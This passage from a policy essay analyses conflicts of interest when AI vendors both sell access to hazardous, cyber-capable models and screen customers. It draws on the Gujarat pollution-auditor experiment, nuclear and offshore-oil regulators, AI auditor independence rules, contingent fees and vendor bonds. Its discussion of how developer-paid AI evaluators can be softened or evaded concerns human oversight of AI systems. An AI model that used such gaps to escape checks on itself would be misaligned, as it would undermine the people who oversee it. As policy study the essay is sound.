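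It is uncertain how much of this the developers will win. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*, Friar gave no revenue forecast in an October interview, and the investment firm Wedbush thought companies were redistributing their security budgets more than expanding them. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) mentions a founder who saw these tools mostly repairing old systems, which suggests that demand might fall once companies have fixed those systems.

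Critics accuse AI developers of creating demand for the protection they sell. Mint described a suspected "create-a-gap-and-fill-it" business model. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter warning that there was little time to prepare for AI attacks. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SiliconANGLE that a developer who gives such warnings while releasing more capable models looks "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". The letter also asked governments to help pay for cyberdefence, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Some of that money could go to the companies that signed the letter.

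Anthropic said it hadn't specifically trained Mythos to hack, and that the ability "emerged as a downstream consequence" of better coding and reasoning, as quoted by The National Law Review. OpenAI trains its Cyber models, including GPT-6 Cyber, to be better at security work and to refuse less of it, according to Shao. Anthropic therefore has a stronger case that the risk from its first release was unintended than OpenAI has for its specialised models. But Anthropic knew what Mythos could do before offering it to anyone, and it has kept building more capable models.

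The developers' main business gives them a reason to fear a disaster. Suppose a developer makes $60 billion a year from selling access and $2 billion from protection. An attack that doubled its sales of protection would bring in another $2 billion, but the developer would lose $5 billion if the government responded by suspending its models for a month. The risk of that loss restrains the developer only if investigators trace the attack to its model. An attack with a rival's model could bring in the same new clients without reducing the developer's revenue from access.

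### Would the danger exist anyway?

The developers' best reply is that they don't control whether the danger appears. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.4-Cyber about a week after Mythos. That was too soon for OpenAI to have built it in response. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Glasswing "really necessary" and said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that in about six months, open-weight models, which anyone can download, would match the leading models at finding bugs.

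Attacks were also increasing before Mythos. Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike counted 89% more AI-assisted attacks in 2025 than in 2024, though CrowdStrike also sells protection. A commentator cited by Wilson (2026) in *What happened in Black October?* said that by October 2026, people with little skill could hack using open-weight models with the safeguards removed, which roughly fits Stamos's forecast.

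If this is right, a developer is responsible only for the difference it makes. Suppose attackers with a Mythos-like model would do $1 billion of damage a month, and open models will be as capable in six months. A developer that releases its model to everyone today adds at most $6 billion of damage, while one that gives it only to defenders adds none, provided no copies leak. If defenders use the six months to fix half the flaws, later damage might fall to $500 million a month. The developer that restricted access would then have reduced total harm, even though it built the model and charged for it.

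The reply that a competitor would have gone ahead anyway is less convincing for the industry as a whole. OpenAI's model is evidence that Anthropic couldn't have prevented the danger alone, but Anthropic's Mythos is equally good evidence that OpenAI couldn't have either. Each company can truthfully say that the other would have gone ahead, but their competition speeds up both, and together they may produce a danger that neither controls.

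Early access also helps only if defenders can act on it. Gallagher pointed out that critical infrastructure operators repair flaws very slowly, because they must schedule the work and a machine that fails to restart can be extremely expensive. Many attacks don't use software flaws at all, so a better flaw-finder would do little to stop them. Only about a quarter of cyber incidents in 2025 at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved a software flaw, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

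In October 2026, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, and reported them privately so that the maintainers could prepare a fix. A software supplier then found the same problem by giving a leading model little more than a request to look for bad vulnerabilities, according to *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026). Amazon reported that attackers were already exploiting PHP four days before the public announcement. AI helped defenders repair the flaws, but anyone with a similar model could apparently have found them. It is unclear how the attackers found them, so it is also unclear whether AI reduced the danger or added to it.

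The subsidies are small compared with the developers' income. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so $100 million of credits equals slightly more than one day's revenue. It spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in that period, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that ratio, the credits would cost it about $55 million. Unless Anthropic had to turn away paying customers, the true cost is probably lower, because that spending also covers the development of new models. Free use can also be marketing, since, according to Mint, clients may find it hard to leave once their systems depend on one supplier. The $4 million in donations seems less likely to be marketing, because it commits nobody to buying Claude.

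### Evidence that could separate the two readings

Growing sales of AI protection would prove little, because sales would rise whether the developers were meeting a danger or creating it. Comparing break-ins at organisations that got early access with break-ins at similar ones that narrowly missed it would be more informative. Simply comparing Glasswing's partners with everyone else would mislead. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which makes them unusually attractive targets. Many also have unusually good security teams.

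Prices after the subsidies end would also help show whether the critics are right. Tilly borrowed a measure from the economic historian Frederic Lane, who called the difference between the price of protection and the cost of producing it "tribute." A prince who spends 50 on protection and collects 75 in taxes takes a tribute of 25. If competition among Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the older security firms keeps prices close to costs, the developers will gain little from the danger. If clients who can't easily switch pay well above cost, that would support the critics.

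The timing of releases could test the claim that others would build such models anyway. If the leading developer paused and rival and open-weight models kept advancing at the same rate, the claim would be stronger. If they slowed down too, that would mean the leader had been producing more of the danger than it admitted.

An investigator could compare how quickly Microsoft fixes insecure default settings when it sells an add-on that protects against the same attack and when it doesn't. If fixes were consistently slower when it sells an add-on, for problems that were equally hard to repair, that would suggest that security sales influence its decisions. Internal records would be more direct evidence, because they could show whether managers delayed a fix to protect add-on sales, like the carmaker with the short-lived brake pads, or because the fix would stop a hospital's old equipment from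 working.

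## Separating the guard from the seller

The simplest remedy is to have one firm sell access and another guard the asset for a fee that doesn't depend on sales. In the running example, the owner could keep the vendor as its sales agent on 20% of revenue and pay a second firm a flat $30 million a year to hold the weights and approve customers. The second firm would earn nothing extra by approving the doubtful customer with $10 million to spend, so the first premise, that pay rises with access, would not apply to it.

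Hiring a second firm to guard the technology for a flat fee leaves the other problems in place. The owner still can't see how carefully that firm works, and a small specialist could cover even less of the damage from a disaster than the vendor could. The flat fee also removes the financial reason to pay for custody work, which was the one good effect of a revenue share.

A second version leaves both roles with the vendor but adds an outside inspector. It targets the third premise, that others cannot fully see how good the oversight is. A third version lets a public body approve customers or stop sales, so refusing a sale no longer depends on the vendor's willingness to lose money. That weakens the second premise, although the public body would still get most of its information from the vendor.

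All three versions can fail if the seller picks and pays the overseer. Suppose the vendor hires the second firm, and the contract earns that firm $3 million a year in profit. If refusing the $10 million customer creates a one-in-five chance that the vendor will replace the firm, refusal costs the firm an average of $600,000 of next year's profit, while approval costs it nothing. The firm's pay then still depends on granting access, much as a credit-rating agency's pay depends on giving favorable ratings when bond issuers can take their business elsewhere.

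### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire an auditor every year, and each factory chose and paid its own. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report and could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But many auditors were evidently making up their readings. Auditors and factories both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), whereas a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

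In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test another arrangement on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one for comparison.

Each plant in the first group had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000,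 which kept the average at 45,000.

The old system produced misleading information. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

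The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new group. So honest firms volunteering for the new system can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. It came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The size of the average effect is a little uncertain, because capping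 a few extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The experiment can't establish which part of the package produced the results, because every plant in the new group got all of it and the sample was too small to test each part alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a fixed fee and no re-checks could keep the money without doing the work, or accept a bribe. If factories still chose their auditors, re-checks would have to deter auditors who could win business by being lenient. Randomly assigned auditors without a decent fee couldn't afford to take the measurements.

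Some evidence hints at what each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, though something else might have changed then too. Higher fees alone are an unlikely explanation, because honest work cost auditors an estimated 26,000 rupees more per plant, while their fees rose by only 21,000 on average.

The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, since the colleges and the auditors might eventually collude.

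The Gujarat audit reform is the best evidence that changing who picks and pays an overseer changes what it reports. Three features made the reform easier there than it would be for a hosted AI model. First, a second team could repeat a measurement at the same place ten days later, whereas nobody can repeat last month's judgement that a customer seemed trustworthy. Second, Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms to choose from, enough to make random assignment meaningful. Third, the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. If an accurate report about a careless AI vendor went to a body with no power to stop sales, the vendor would have little reason to change.

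### The Atomic Energy Commission

Governments have often made one public body responsible for both promoting a dangerous technology and keeping it safe, and later separated the two roles. The classic case is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which a 1954 law required both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from the stations' hazards. The commission took no share of the electricity sales, but its leaders' reputations depended on the industry's growth.

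The Commission's handling of bad news suggests that its role in promoting nuclear power affected its oversight. In 1957, it published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. A mid-1960s update for larger reactors put the figure as high as 45,000. The Commission withheld the update until 1973, when it faced the threat of a lawsuit. It had a reason besides self-interest, since the researchers had assumed that nearly every safety system would fail and the public might have read the number as a forecast. But an agency that wasn't also promoting nuclear power would have had less to fear from publishing it.

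The Commission had tried a partial separation in 1961, when it put its regulatory staff under their own director, but the same five commissioners still ran both sides. In 1974, Congress abolished the Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

Five years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the old agency, and moving them to a new one did not necessarily change their view of nuclear power. This counts against the idea that separation is enough, although the accident came too early to show what a generation of new staff would have done.

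### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, is a closer parallel because it collected money. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on what they produced, and inspected their rigs. In 2008, it brought in more than $20 billion. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

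Within a month, the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, decided to split the MMS into three agencies, for leasing, safety and revenue. He said that it had "three distinct and conflicting missions", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). The presidential commission on the spill agreed, concluding that the MMS had a built-in incentive to promote drilling from the beginning and had repeatedly put revenue ahead of safety. It also found that the agency lacked the money and the trained engineers to oversee deep-water drilling.

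In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2017) disputes that competing missions explain such disasters. Besides the MMS, he examines the Federal Reserve, which supervised banks before the 2008 crisis while also managing the economy, and the Japanese nuclear regulator at the time of the Fukushima accident. He combines a statistical analysis of regulators with a detailed study of offshore oil, and argues that giving an agency two missions can sometimes work better than separating them.

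One strength of his challenge is that it addresses a selection problem. Commentators examine an agency's structure after the agency has failed, and if they find two missions, they blame the structure. To learn whether two missions make failure more likely, they would also have to count the two-mission agencies that did well and the single-mission agencies that did badly. The Office of Thrift Supervision, for instance, supervised American savings banks and had no royalties to collect, yet it failed badly before the 2008 crisis. It was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank could switch to another regulator by changing its legal form.

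The Minerals Management Service (MMS) also fits the official account less neatly than the agency's critics suggest. The royalty collectors worked mainly in Colorado, far from the inspectors in the Gulf, and neither group received a percentage of the royalties. But leasing and safety were in the same division, and the royalty collectors and inspectors worked under the same director. If revenue influenced safety, it probably did so through the director and his superiors in Washington.

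The agency's political superiors may matter more than its structure. *Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary on an interview with a former head of the MMS's Gulf office, argues that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the region expected when it sped up drilling permits. If that is right, a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure from the same politicians. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) considers the criticism of the agency well deserved, but it too attributes the disaster to several failures, including BP's.

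Comparisons with other countries suggest that separation helps, but they don't prove it. Britain moved offshore safety away from its energy department after the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988, and Norway created a separate safety authority in 2004. From 2004 to 2009, the rate of offshore worker deaths on the job per hour worked was over four times as high in US waters as in European waters. But Britain and Norway had also begun requiring each operator to show that its own installation was safe, and this may explain more of the difference than separation does.

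Splitting the American agency did not quickly fix its problems. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau still hadn't fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced its rules. Carrigan therefore seems right to doubt that combining the two roles fully explains the agency's failures, or that separating them is a complete cure. Those doubts don't refute the narrower claim that a stake in revenue makes an overseer somewhat more lenient. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence for that claim than any of these disasters.

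### A share of Nvidia's chip sales to China

The United States has recently moved in the opposite direction with advanced AI chips. It requires companies to have a licence to sell them to China, on national security grounds. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from certain chips sold to China in exchange for export licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December, he announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government.

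The 15% share was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that officials expected the share but had published no regulation requiring it. The H200 arrangement avoided some of these objections. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering licences for such chips case by case, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tested them first. The government also put a 25% tariff on imports of a narrow class of advanced chips. Nvidia has its chips made mainly in Taiwan, so those bound for China incur the tariff when they enter the United States for testing.

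The deal had earned little by early 2026. That February, Nvidia said it had licences for small quantities of H200s but no revenue from them yet, and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

The licensing state now has the same two roles as the vendor, since it decides who may buy a restricted product and collects part of the price. But the money is less of a temptation for the state. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of chips a year under the scheme, the government would receive $2.5 billion, about 0.05% of its yearly revenue. A government is also responsible for the country's security in a way that a vendor isn't, which gives it something like Olson's encompassing interest.

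But the people who decide on licences may care about more than the Treasury's balance. A president can present the payments as a success, and a later official who wanted to stop the sales would have to explain the lost income. The government's share also makes its decisions harder for outsiders to interpret. Approval of a sale is weaker evidence that officials think the risk acceptable when the government takes 25% than when it earns nothing.

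### Who picks and pays an AI auditor

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators today. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer invites or pays for them. In either case, the developer largely controls what evaluators test, how long they have and what they may publish. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, likewise describes its member firms as arranging third-party assessments "where appropriate".

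Some evaluators, such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, don't accept payment for their risk assessments. Developers do give METR access to their models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes one source of conflict, but an evaluator still can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. If it expects to need access again, it has a reason to soften its criticism.

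In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This could considerably weaken the third premise, since evaluators who sit with the staff can see work that never appears in a report. It could also make them feel like colleagues of the people they are checking. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing the findings had already begun.

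In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose stricter independence rules for auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from choosing an auditor for leniency, and people moving between developers and auditors would first have to complete a cooling-off period. They also want a non-profit body that could check the auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

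Under these rules, the developer still pays the auditor for now. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay, but would let audits start before those are in place. That may be sensible, because waiting for a perfect funding system could mean no audits at all. Compared with Gujarat, though, the proposal relies heavily on disclosure. The Gujarat regulator knew that factories paid their auditors, and this knowledge didn't make the reports more accurate.

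The proposal also grades audits on four levels by how much they rely on the company's word. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend largely on information from the developer. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and no one yet knows how to do that in practice.

AEF-1, a standard for evaluators themselves, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the network's public launch together with a new standard for independent evaluations. One AEF-1 rule, as Kalkar and colleagues summarise it, bars anyone from evaluating a company in which they or a close relative directly own shares. Compliance is easy to check and the rule deals with an obvious conflict, but it doesn't cover an evaluator whose employer gets half its income from the developer being evaluated.

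Paying evaluators from a different account would not deal with friendship and shared opinions. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with developers' staff, so the two groups often know one another and think about AI risks in similar ways. The people who write the rules have interests too. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from a requirement to hire them.

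### State laws and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of leading AI models to have their assessments of catastrophic risk independently audited every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law names no public body to approve them. If a developer pays for its own audit, "financially independent" can only mean that the auditor has no other financial tie to the developer, such as shares or a consulting contract.

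Illinois requires developers to be audited but does not decide who is qualified to audit them. Under California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, a state agency will designate organisations as evaluators if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none of these laws assigns an auditor to a developer or takes control of the auditor's payment away from the developer. In a voluntary system, unlike Gujarat's, a developer that expects a bad result can also skip the audit. To encourage participation, Connecticut lets a company that passes a check in its trial programme use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This may attract developers, but it also gives them more reason to look for a lenient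 evaluator, because a favourable report becomes more valuable.

Proposals in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. A separate draft bill would protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would encourage more organisations to do the work, but it would also give evaluators less reason to be careful.

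The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Kalkar and her co-authors see it as endorsing the existing system, in which companies choose and pay their evaluators, and fear that it will devalue independent checks.

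### Contingent fees in financial auditing

Financial auditors also take money from the companies they check, but American rules bar a listed company's auditor from accepting a contingent fee from that company for any service. A contingent fee depends on a particular finding or result. For example, an accounting firm can't take 20% of the tax it saves a client and then audit the client's tax bill, because it would be checking a number that determined its pay.

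A vendor's revenue share is a contingent fee in this sense, because it depends on how many customers the vendor approves, which is what the vendor is supposed to judge. If the same ban applied to anyone who screened customers for a dangerous AI model, the screener could still charge a flat fee or an hourly rate. The first premise would then be false for that work, at least within a single contract.

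Banning contingent fees doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please a client in order to win the next contract. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron. Those fees gave it a strong reason to keep Enron happy, even without a contingent fee. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made independent board members responsible for hiring the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar rule that would bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they evaluate.

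A ban on all contingent fees could also rule out useful ones. In the second year in Gujarat, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched repeat readings, so an accurate report could earn the bonus whether the factory was clean or filthy. A rule should target the harmful kind of contingent fee, which rewards one finding over another.

### A common fund

The AI proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fund. Developers would pay fees set by rule, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in running the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, which would serve roughly the same purpose as Gujarat's re-checks. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto use of the reserve.

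Part of the design for this separation comes from the board that oversees American company auditors, which is funded by compulsory fees from listed companies. The precedent covers only half of the idea, because those fees pay for inspections of auditors' work and each company still hires its own auditor. Drug regulation is a better match in this respect. Manufacturers have paid fees towards the government's review of their drugs since 1992, but they can't choose another reviewer.

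An earlier proposal, published by Tech Policy Press, would have developers contribute voluntarily to a shared fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first instalment. This could start sooner than a compulsory fund. But the fund would pay for assessments of the Forum's own members, and a company unhappy with the results could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, has a similar problem. Meta can't take back the initial $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue.

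### Lost expertise, gaps and excessive caution

People who do a job learn things that an outsider doesn't. According to Carrigan, when Congress considered ending the Federal Reserve's role in supervising banks, the Fed's defenders argued that examining banks gave it information for setting interest rates and for deciding which banks to lend to in a crisis. The same is true of a vendor whose sales staff know why a customer suddenly wants ten times as much access, and of one that both prevents and detects break-ins. When Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission, it said that each half should keep enough technical resources for its work, evidently because it saw a risk that one might not.

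An outside AI evaluator usually starts with less knowledge of what it is inspecting than a nuclear inspector who has changed offices. Developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and have sometimes given evaluators very little time. When the work is complicated, an evaluator may also need several years at the same company to learn how it operates. Duflo and her co-authors suggest longer assignments for this reason, though these also give the evaluator more time to become friendly with the company.

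Separation also leaves gaps between the two bodies. Suppose the seller notices that a customer is paying from six different accounts, and the guard notices that the same customer asks about power-station software at night. Either fact alone might be innocent. A single firm that knew both would probably investigate, but two firms may each assume that the other is doing so. A case in Michigan shows how responsibility can get lost. The state's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency couldn't supply it completely or on time, which hampered later audits.

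A guard with no stake in useful access may also refuse too often. If it earns a flat fee, it might lose its contract if a customer did something terrible with the model, but nobody is likely to punish it for refusing a hospital that would have used the model well.

Critics say the NRC became this kind of overseer. They point out that after it took over in 1975, no reactor it had licensed from first application onwards began operating until 2023. High construction costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of that, so the record doesn't show how much was the regulator's fault. Congress found the criticism persuasive enough to order the NRC, in 2024, to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. This restored a little of the concern for the industry that Congress had removed 50 years before.

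Drug regulation offers a way to encourage useful access without rewarding approval. A manufacturer pays the review fee whether the government approves or rejects the drug, and the government commits to deadlines for its decision. Reviewers therefore have a reason to decide promptly, although they may rush difficult cases to meet a deadline. A firm that screened AI customers could work on similar terms, with a fee for each application and a time limit for each answer. The fee would need to be the same for refusals and approvals, and the seller would need to have no influence over which screening firm received the next application.

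Excessive caution and revenue sharing both cause harm mostly in use control, and revenue sharing improves custody of the weights. An owner who can separate only one task from the seller should therefore usually separate decisions about customers, and let the firm with a stake in future revenue keep guarding the weights. But that firm also runs the servers, so it holds the logs that the people judging its customers would need.

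## Contract terms when one vendor keeps both roles

Sometimes an owner has to leave both roles with one vendor, for example because only one company has data centres secure enough for the model, or because giving a second company access to the servers would create another target for thieves. The owner can still change what the vendor earns, what it stands to lose and who can see its work.

Suppose the model brings in $120 million a year and the vendor keeps 20%, or $24 million. The doubtful customer from the earlier examples then applies for access. It would pay $10 million, of which the vendor would keep $2 million, and it has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that does $1 billion of harm to outsiders.

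### Paying for reviews and approved uses

The owner could pay the vendor a fixed fee, say $20,000, for every customer it reviews, whether it admits or refuses them. This is meant to remove the first premise, that the vendor's pay rises with the access it sells. If the vendor also keeps a revenue share, the fee achieves almost nothing, because the vendor would earn $20,000 by refusing the doubtful customer and $2,020,000 by admitting it. The fee has to replace the share, at least for the staff who make the decision. Paying the vendor $2 million for each refusal would also remove the difference, but the vendor could then profit by inviting applications it meant to refuse.

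Bank loan officers also judge applicants, and their pay affects their judgement. In experiments reported in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013) found that experienced officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky when their pay was more permissive. A 2011 draft by Cole and colleagues describes three pay schemes. One rewarded every loan made, another rewarded only loans that performed well, and the third also penalised defaults. A salaried reviewer whose bonus depends on admitting customers may therefore sincerely come to believe that a doubtful customer is safe.

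A fee per review also rewards speed, so a vendor could approve a hundred customers a day without reading their paperwork. The owner can check for this by submitting fake applications with obvious warning signs.

Alternatively, the vendor could receive its 20% only on uses the owner has approved. If a customer with approval to write payroll software started probing other companies' networks, the vendor would earn nothing from that part of the customer's spending. The vendor could evade this term by describing uses generously on the approval form. It would also have a reason not to look for misdescribed uses, because it would lose money by reporting them. On Amazon's service, where Anthropic sees only a form about each new customer's plans, the term would depend on what the customer chose to write. Approval also protects the public only if the owner is careful, but the owner would keep $8 million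 of the doubtful customer's money.

### Income during a safety pause

If someone finds a flaw that lets customers get around the safety rules, the vendor may have to stop sales until engineers fix it. At a 20% share of $120 million a year, each month's pause costs the vendor $2 million. The owner can promise to replace that income. Good oversight would still reduce sales, as in the second premise, but the vendor would no longer lose income as a result.

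A guarantee of the full $2 million a month may be too much. If the vendor saves $500,000 a month on electricity and support staff while sales are stopped, the guarantee makes a pause more profitable than selling, and the vendor may delay the repair. A guarantee of $1.5 million would leave it no better or worse off if all the customers return. If a tenth of them leave for good, the vendor loses $2.4 million a year and still has a reason to keep quiet about the flaw.

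A vendor could also pass off an ordinary breakdown as a safety pause. The owner could limit this abuse by reducing the payments after two or three months, regardless of who caused the flaw. If the owner instead refused to pay whenever the vendor's carelessness caused the flaw, a vendor that suspected it had been careless would hide the problem.

The guarantee makes the owner more reluctant to pause sales, since it already loses $8 million in a paused month and would owe the vendor another $1.5 million. A reserve fund would avoid this because the owner would give up the money whether or not anyone stopped sales. Setting aside 1.25% of sales would pay for one month's guarantee a year.

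### Becker and Stigler's bond

A bond is money that the vendor deposits at the start and forfeits if it fails. The bond weakens the fourth premise, that the vendor does not bear the full harm of a failure.

The economic argument for bonds comes from *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which examines how a government could keep police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes. Suppose someone offers an officer $10,000, and his superiors have a one in four chance of finding out and dismissing him. If he cares only about money, he will refuse when dismissal would cost him more than $40,000. The government can make dismissal cost him that much by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere, with enough of it late in his career that he always has future pay to lose.

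High wages are expensive, so Becker and Stigler have the officer pay an entrance fee. He recovers the money through higher wages and finally a pension, as long as he stays honest. The fee therefore acts as a bond, and the government doesn't have to overpay honest officers.

Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, apply the idea to employees who shirk or steal. An employer can deter cheating with a bond at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. The vendor loses its bond only if the customer causes a disaster and someone traces it to the vendor. With *g* for the vendor's gain, *m* for the chance of misuse and *q* for the chance of tracing it, as before, the bond *B* has to satisfy

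*B > g/(mq)*

The vendor gains $2 million from the doubtful customer. If investigators trace every disaster, the bond must exceed $2 million divided by 0.02, or $100 million. If they trace only half, it must exceed $200 million. Future profit that the vendor would lose counts towards these totals, so a vendor with $40 million in future profit at stake would need a bond of just over $60 million if investigators trace every disaster.

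A $100 million bond is enough for this customer but too small for some others. If a similar customer had a 1.5% chance of causing the same disaster, the expected harm would be $15 million, more than the $10 million it pays. The vendor would expect to lose only $1.5 million of its bond, so it would still accept the customer. If every disaster gets traced, a $200 million bond, or 20% of the harm, would make the vendor refuse exactly the customers it should. This matches the earlier result that a vendor's share of the harm should equal its share of the revenue.

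Because the vendor can lose a bond only once, a bond that deters it from accepting one high-risk customer may not deter it from accepting ten. Suppose the bond is $105 million, and each customer would bring in $2 million and has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The vendor would refuse a single customer, because it would expect to lose $2.1 million. Ten customers would bring in $20 million, but the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 18%, so the vendor would expect to lose only $19.2 million and would accept them all. The owner could prevent this by requiring a separate bond for each high-risk customer.

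Holding a bond also costs money. If the vendor borrows $100 million at 9% and the bond earns 4% in safe government debt, the vendor pays a net $5 million a year. The owner will probably have to cover this. If the owner raises the vendor's share to about 24% to do so, the doubtful customer becomes worth $2.4 million to the vendor, and the bond has to grow to about $121 million. A flat payment of $5 million covers the cost without making the customer worth more to the vendor.

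### Why employers rarely ask for bonds

In Dickens and colleagues' simplest model, employers should spend nothing on watching their staff and rely on huge bonds. Real employers do nearly the opposite, partly because workers don't have enough cash. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down because its managers couldn't stop operators from sleeping in the control room, and its owners then spent about $14 million a month on replacement power. No operator could have posted a bond that size. Dickens and colleagues doubt that lack of cash is the whole explanation, because most workers have some savings and employers don't ask them to post even those. A cloud company could easily post $100 million, though a small specialist might not be able to.

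An owner that would receive a $100 million bond after a failure also has a reason to claim a failure when none has happened. Sending the money to charity doesn't fully solve this, because the owner could still threaten to have the bond forfeited unless the vendor accepted a lower share. The parties would need an arbitrator to work out what had happened, and the arbitrator would need records that the vendor usually holds.

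Courts might also refuse to enforce a large forfeit. According to Dickens and colleagues, judges under American and English common law don't enforce a contract term that makes one side pay far more than the other side lost. If the doubtful customer harms strangers and the owner itself loses $5 million, a judge could see a $100 million forfeit as such a term. English law has been more flexible since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, and courts there now consider whether the sum is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. A bond that a government required as a condition of a licence might avoid this problem altogether.

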